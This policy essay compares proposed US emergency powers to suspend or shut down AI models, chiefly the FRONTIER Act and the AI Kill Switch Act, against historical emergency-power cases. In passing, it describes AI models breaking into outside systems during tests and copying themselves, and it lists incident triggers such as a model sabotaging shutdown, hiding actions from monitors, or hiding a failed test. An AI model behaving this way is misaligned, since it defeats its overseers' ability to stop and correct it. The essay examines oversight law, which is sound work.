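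Several circumstances made it easier for the justices to rule against the seizure. No statute authorised it, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it. The companies wanted their mills back and could afford to sue at once, and the seizure was simple to undo. Justice Robert Jackson warned in the case that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) applies his warning to the present.

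Importers waited longer for a ruling on President Trump's emergency tariffs, which began in February 2025 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The US Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on May 28, 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during its appeal. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. By then, importers had paid well over $100 billion. A court can order refunds to importers, but not to shoppers who paid higher prices.

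In both cases, the first judge ruled fairly quickly and a higher court then suspended the ruling. The suspension delayed relief for the steel companies by about a month and for the importers by almost nine months. How long a challenged order stays in force can therefore depend more on what happens during the appeal than on how fast the first judge rules.

Michigan and other challengers asked a court to review the first Campbell order in July 2025. The order expired that August, about nine months before the court heard the case. Courts usually refuse to decide disputes over expired orders, but they make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", as the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. The Department of Energy's own complaints procedure was also too slow for the second Campbell order, which expired in November 2025. The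 department received objections in September and responded the following January, according to its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026).

At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that Congress had given the secretary "sole discretion to determine how much risk is too much risk", as S&P Global reports. The judges disagreed. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), issued on September 11, limits the power to risks of substantial harm that need immediate action by the department rather than the states. The judges found that the department had shown only that a shortage was possible, without specifying its likely size, time or place, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. They cancelled the order more than a year after it had expired.

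Two months later, Wright issued the seventh Campbell order. *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay* (Daly, 2026) describes this as defiance. The department may have a technical defence, because the judges had cancelled only the first order, and the department had asked the full court to rehear the case on October 26, which normally delays a ruling's formal effect. But if this is lawful, an official can keep using a power the court has rejected until the appeals end, by replacing each order before judges rule on it.

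| Action | From the action to the main ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 55 days | Mills returned the same day |
| Emergency tariffs, 2025 | About a year | Tariffs under that Act unlawful; refunds due |
| First Campbell order, 2025 | Almost 16 months | Expired order cancelled; plant still under orders in December 2026 |

Other rulings came too late to affect the emergency. The Supreme Court rejected Hawaii's military trials of civilians after martial law had ended, and AIG's shareholders waited almost seven years for a first ruling, which awarded them no damages. Late rulings can still discourage later officials from acting the same way, but the steel ruling had a much greater effect because it came while the government still held the mills.

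### A court decision within a day

After the 2008 rescues, Congress tried to fit a court into a financial crisis. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which normally handles failed banks, take over other large financial firms and wind them up. For most firms, it works like this:

1. Two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend the takeover.
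2. The Treasury secretary consults the president and decides whether the firm is failing and whether its collapse would seriously harm the financial system.
3. If the firm's directors object, the secretary files a secret petition with a federal court in Washington.
4. The judge has 24 hours to rule. If the judge has not ruled by then, the secretary wins automatically.
5. The FDIC has three years to finish, with up to two extensions of a year each.

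No government has used Title II, so nobody knows how a judge would behave. The law lets the judge review only whether the firm is a financial company and whether the secretary's finding that it is failing was "arbitrary and capricious", a standard that favours the government. The judge cannot review the secretary's reason for the takeover, the claim that the firm's collapse would endanger the economy. An appeal does not suspend the takeover. Dyzenhaus would probably call this a grey hole, meaning that judicial review exists but has little substance.

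Congress made approval automatic because a firm in the middle of a run could collapse before a judge finished reviewing the case. But the rule also lets a judge avoid responsibility by doing nothing. Legislators could instead have let the takeover begin at once and lapse after three days unless a judge approved it. That would be riskier for a bank, because depositors would fear the lapse, but it would suit an order to isolate a computer system, which can usually be reconnected.

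Surveillance offers better evidence about fast review, because American judges have done such reviews for decades. In an emergency, the attorney general can start a national security wiretap at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the wiretap must stop and the government generally cannot use what it learned. From 1979 to 2012, the court rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 applications of all kinds, but that count may understate its scrutiny. Its presiding judge reported that over three months in 2013, the court's questions led to substantial changes in about 24 percent of applications.

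The surveillance court also shows that quick review can miss errors. In 2016 and 2017 four of its judges approved wiretaps on a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. The judges had only the government's account, and nobody represented the target.

Review within hours can therefore be a real check, but only on questions that a judge can settle with the evidence at hand and with someone present to contest it. In the invented freight incident, late detection left 58 hours to decide, so a ruling within 24 hours would still leave 34. In that day, a judge could establish whether the developer had refused to act, whether the order covered only the infected machines, and when it would expire, but not how dangerous the model was. A fuller hearing a week later could assess the danger while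 the order was still in force and a ruling could change it.

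## Proposed emergency powers over AI compared

Neither of the two most detailed emergency bills in Congress would guarantee a developer a court ruling within a day. Under one, a month could pass before any court could review most objections to a shutdown order. The bills show what their drafters would let officials do and which abuses the drafters tried to prevent, but they are not evidence of how officials would behave, because neither is law.

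Both bills date from July 23, 2026. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the bill concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 provides for emergency orders. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Its main aim is to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

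| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Text and status | Text of July 22, 2026; not law; revised version announced in November | Text of July 13, 2026; not law |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident has occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing 10 deaths |
| Decider | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
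| Permitted orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Any "proportionate" action, including shutdown |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then 90 | No limit |
| Renewal | Any number of times, with a new finding each time | Not needed |
| Review | Hearing at the Commerce Department; courts mostly wait for a final order | Petition to the same secretary within 48 hours; petition to a court within 60 days |
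| Report to Congress | Within 3 days | Required, but with no deadline |
| Exit | Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets its criteria or the risk has passed | No rule |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An emergency order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so it could stop a test like the ones that led to the 2026 break-ins. The feared harm must also come from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

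The word "imminent" restricts the commerce secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the harm itself is not close. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent poses that risk today and may still pose it in three years. A court might read more urgency into the word, much as the D.C. Circuit did when it limited the energy secretary's emergency power. Otherwise, the secretary could keep renewing an order for as long as the model had the dangerous ability.

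An order would go through up to four stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists and serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The developer can see all the information behind the order. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it, but may also choose the hearing officer.
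3. The secretary can then issue a final order with a written finding. If the developer does not ask for a hearing, this can happen once the 10 days are over. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. A final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

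A secretary who does nothing therefore loses the power. If the hearing decision is late, there can be no final order, and the provisional one still lapses on day 45. The secretary also cannot replace it with another provisional order on the same facts, which blocks the Egyptian method of letting an emergency expire and then declaring a new one.

The rules for ending an order are also fairly strict. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, whereas Hawaii's military governor never had to write down what would end military rule. The secretary must lift the order if the developer meets those criteria or if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can ask for an order to be lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

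The renewal rule is weaker because the same official makes every finding and can renew without limit. The energy secretary also gave fresh reasons for the order keeping the Campbell coal plant open, and renewed it six times.

### Forty-five days without a court

Under the FRONTIER Act, no court may review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one. The only exception is for claims that section 8, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The public might not learn about the suspension, because the secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

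The exception may be too narrow to cover an order issued for a bad motive. In March 2026 a judge blocked the Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic after finding that the government had probably punished the company for its criticism. Anthropic was challenging how officials had used a law, whereas the exception covers challenges to the law itself, so a developer with a similar complaint might have to wait for a final order. A judge might hear the case anyway, since American courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

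The drafters can reasonably argue that a hearing produces a record a court can later examine, and that a judge who knows little about the model could lift an order that was preventing a disaster. But neither is a reason to keep a judge from checking simpler points in the first week, such as whether the secretary gave a reason for skipping notice.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days. The courts must move quickly, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, and the order normally stays in force during the case. Judges can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a standard that favours the government. A 90-day order could easily expire before the appeals finished, though the developer could also challenge each renewal.

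### The only route for the president

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. This would prevent some of the improvisation that is likely under present law, such as using the Defense Production Act to divert computer chips from a training run. A president who tried it anyway would be in a weaker legal position than Truman was when he seized the steel mills in 1952, because Congress had declined to authorize such seizures but had not expressly forbidden them.

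Whether the clause applies depends on why officials acted. It would not have stopped the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic, because the Pentagon's reason was not a belief that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe. The clause covers "conditioning" a model's use as well as stopping it, so it might apply to the unpublished system for approving new models that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls "de facto" licensing. Conner notes that outsiders could not tell which models the system covered. A developer that sued would have to show that officials feared an imminent catastrophe rather than something milder.

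Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version still gives the government power to block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July version's time limits and restrictions on courts could also change.

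### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives its emergency power to the homeland security secretary, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An incident must already have occurred, so the secretary could not act on a forecast alone. But three of the four kinds of incident require no harm:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
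- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

Read literally, this would include a coding assistant that hid a failed test from its monitor. The secretary would have the power to give orders in such a case, although the response would have to be proportionate.

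The bill is narrower in which companies it covers. It applies only to companies that sell access to a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earned them at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that had spent billions on models but released none would be exempt. The homeland security secretary must update these definitions every year, so the official who issues the orders would also help decide who could receive them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

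The AI Kill Switch Act also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face when they introduced the bill, but that break-in began in an OpenAI test. The exclusion may not account for this because the bill's text dates from July 13, before OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21.

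A lawyer for the government could argue that an attack on another company's real computers is not part of any test, whatever the tester intended. The bill partly supports this, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But it does not define "other structured testing", and a developer would argue that a badly controlled test is still a test. The exclusion sensibly aims to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. It would do this equally well if it ended once a model reached an outsider's system.

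A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. Under the FRONTIER Act, a secretary who misses the hearing deadline risks losing the order.

The Kill Switch Act gives companies better access to courts. It doesn't require a company to wait for the secretary before petitioning the federal appeals court in Washington, so the company could file on the first day. The court might wait for a decision on a pending request for reconsideration, but that would take about a week at most. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

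The 60-day limit on petitions is a more serious problem, because the orders never expire. An order that was justified when issued may be pointless by day 200, after the period for challenging it has closed. The company could ask the secretary to lift it and perhaps sue over a refusal under general administrative law, but the bill provides no procedure and no test for when an order should end.

### One incident under both bills

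Suppose the developer in the freight incident earns more than $500 million a year selling access to its model. The model broke into the freight firm while doing paid work for another customer, and it left copies of itself on the firm's computers. The firm transports chlorine, so officials can reasonably fear more than 50 serious injuries. In each version of events, an order reaches the developer on day 0.

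| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce secretary suspends the model without notice | Homeland security secretary orders a shutdown and help with deleting the copies |
| 1 | Developer asks for a hearing | Developer can petition a federal appeals court |
| 2 | | Last day to ask the secretary to reconsider |
| 3 | Four congressional committees must have the order | |
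| 7 | | Silence now counts as a refusal |
| 20 | Developer repairs the model and asks for the order to end | Developer repairs the model, but has no set procedure for ending the order |
| 31 | Secretary doubts the repair, rejects the objection and issues a final order; a court can now review it | |
| 34 | Deadline for answering the developer's request | |
| 60 | | Last day to petition the court |
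| 121 | Final order lapses unless renewed | Order continues |

With three full renewals, the FRONTIER order would last until day 391. Congress would hear about it within 3 days, whereas under the other bill the homeland security secretary must report "upon an order" and could dispute how soon that is. Neither bill makes an order depend on a vote in Congress.

Either secretary could act on day 0, so the law would not use up any of the decision window. Most of the safeguards come later. When the developer detected the freight break-in early, the window was 180 hours, or seven and a half days. Under FRONTIER, the hearing decision on day 31 would come more than three weeks after that window closed. The court could rule sooner if the secretary moved faster, but the developer could not force this.

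Small changes to the facts would change which bill applied. If the freight firm carried furniture and the likely damage was $200 million, the commerce secretary probably could not act under FRONTIER, but the homeland security secretary could. If the model had escaped from a developer's own test, the commerce secretary could act and the homeland security secretary might not be able to.

Passing both bills might not fill these gaps. Under FRONTIER, no other law authorises an order because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. The developer could therefore argue that the homeland security secretary's order was unenforceable. The government would answer that the order was based on an incident that had already happened. Two cabinet departments and the developer could then spend the first days of an emergency arguing about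 who was in charge.

### Which clauses leave room for direction

Neither bill plainly forbids direction orders. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids them because it only lets the secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work. The secretary could not send engineers to the freight firm, make a developer keep a model running for hospitals, or remove a chief executive.

The secretary could still direct a developer to some extent by attaching conditions to a restriction. A restriction can apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, and can depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". The secretary could therefore forbid all use of the model except by three named customers, with a filter of the secretary's choice. Few companies would hold out for long, because a developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully broke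 the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The rule on lifting orders is a useful protection here. If a developer removes the danger in a way the secretary had not thought of, the secretary must lift the order even if the developer has not met the stated criteria. The developer would still have to convince the secretary that the danger was gone.

The exclusivity clause covers only actions that limit a developer's work, so it does not stop the government from directing companies under other laws. A president could still use the Defense Production Act to make a security firm put the clean-up ahead of its other work.

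Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" cutting off users or shutting the system down. Those are only examples, so an order could also tell the developer's engineers to find and delete copies, change how the model works, or install a particular monitor. The text does not rule out an order to replace the manager in charge, though a court might find that disproportionate.

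This gives overseers the clearest opening in either bill to take command, but it also makes the Kill Switch Act more useful when stopping the AI is not enough. In the freight incident, only the Kill Switch Act would let the secretary order the developer to help with the copies. The bill could have allowed this more safely by listing such help as a permitted order with an expiry date.

The bill gives a few directions in advance. A company under an order must preserve the model's weights and records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Before any emergency, the secretary must also consider whether to require a way of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Such a requirement would help hospitals and power grids, and would leave officials with fewer choices to make under pressure.

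### Other proposals

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer says they were still seeking advice on the text.

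According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary would get the power to issue halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Those measures include placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. For up to 18 months, the secretary could stop a model but would lack the evaluators needed to know when that was necessary. Japan's nuclear regulator had a similar problem at Fukushima. Starting with the evaluators would also be risky, since they might find a dangerous model that nobody could stop.

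SAFE's ordinary powers may matter more than its emergency ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also set how much human oversight a company must keep. They think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Even without an emergency, the centre could limit how fast a developer improves a model, which is one of the developer's main operating decisions.

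Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under a licensing system, the government does not need to show an emergency, because no model can be released without approval. A slow or hostile regulator could block a release by not answering. Licensing would also come too late to help if a model escaped during testing, unless the licence conditions also covered development.

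Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that an earlier Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws.

States may want emergency powers of their own. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists California's November 18 recommendations among proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. California also wants to set baseline safety standards. Even the July version of FRONTIER might have allowed a state shutdown order, because its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials and its ban on state rules covers transparency, audits and incident reports. A developer could then win a case against a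 federal order and still have to obey a state one.

### Objections to shutdown powers

It may be too early for such powers. Nobody died in the 2026 incidents, developers stopped several of the models themselves, and rules written for today's systems may fit later ones badly. Research on constitutions gives this objection some support, since governments seem to declare more emergencies where the rules make it easy. But if Congress waits, it might write a law in a few frightened days after a serious incident. A narrow power that expires seems less risky than a law written that way, though the case for waiting is stronger when the proposal is the Kill Switch Act, which allows open-ended orders.

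A shutdown order also cannot reach copied weights. The FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would not bind a thief, and the freight firm may not know that it has a stolen copy. The Kill Switch Act might not cover a developer that only offers its weights for download, because that developer does not sell access through a hosted service.

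This leaves a gap in the bills, but they could still help. In the 2026 incidents, the models ran on machines that developers or their contractors controlled, so an order could have stopped them if anyone had known in time. Stopping the original model can also prevent it from making more copies. For copies that already exist, a court warrant like the one the FBI used in 2021 is a better tool than an order to the developer.

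The fear that a government would use these powers against companies it dislikes is harder to answer, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. Under FRONTIER, a secretary would need a written basis for an order and would have to show the developer the evidence if the developer asked for a hearing. Courts could normally step in only after a final order, so a judge might never review a provisional order that the secretary let lapse. An honest hearing would expose a weak case, but it could come a month later, after customers had moved to a rival, and the bill provides no compensation for a mistaken order. The Kill Switch Act offers a faster route to court but sets much looser conditions for issuing an order. Neither bill requires the secretary to explain why an order covers one company's model but not a competitor's similar model.

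Some people will think the powers would come too slowly to matter. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September, with new rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

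Even with a law in place, officials could act too late because they might not learn of an incident in time. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the harm in the freight example became irreversible after 10 days. FRONTIER is faster for the largest developers, which must hire an independent verifier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. If the verifier learned of the freight break-in when the developer did, early detection would leave 108 hours for a decision after the referral. With late detection, the referral could lawfully arrive 14 hours after the harm became irreversible. Shorter reporting deadlines would probably help more than stronger orders.

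Bureau of AI raises the more practical question of whether anyone knows what evidence would trigger a shutdown or has tested the procedure. FRONTIER is clear about how large a harm must be, but not how likely. It requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, which one secretary could read as 1 percent and another as 30 percent. Before issuing a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for one, and section 8 sets no deadline for publishing them.

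The Kill Switch Act requires companies to keep a working shutdown capability, but not to practise using it. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a switch failed during a real emergency, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September 2026, the company might owe no fine as long as it repaired the switch within those 30 days.
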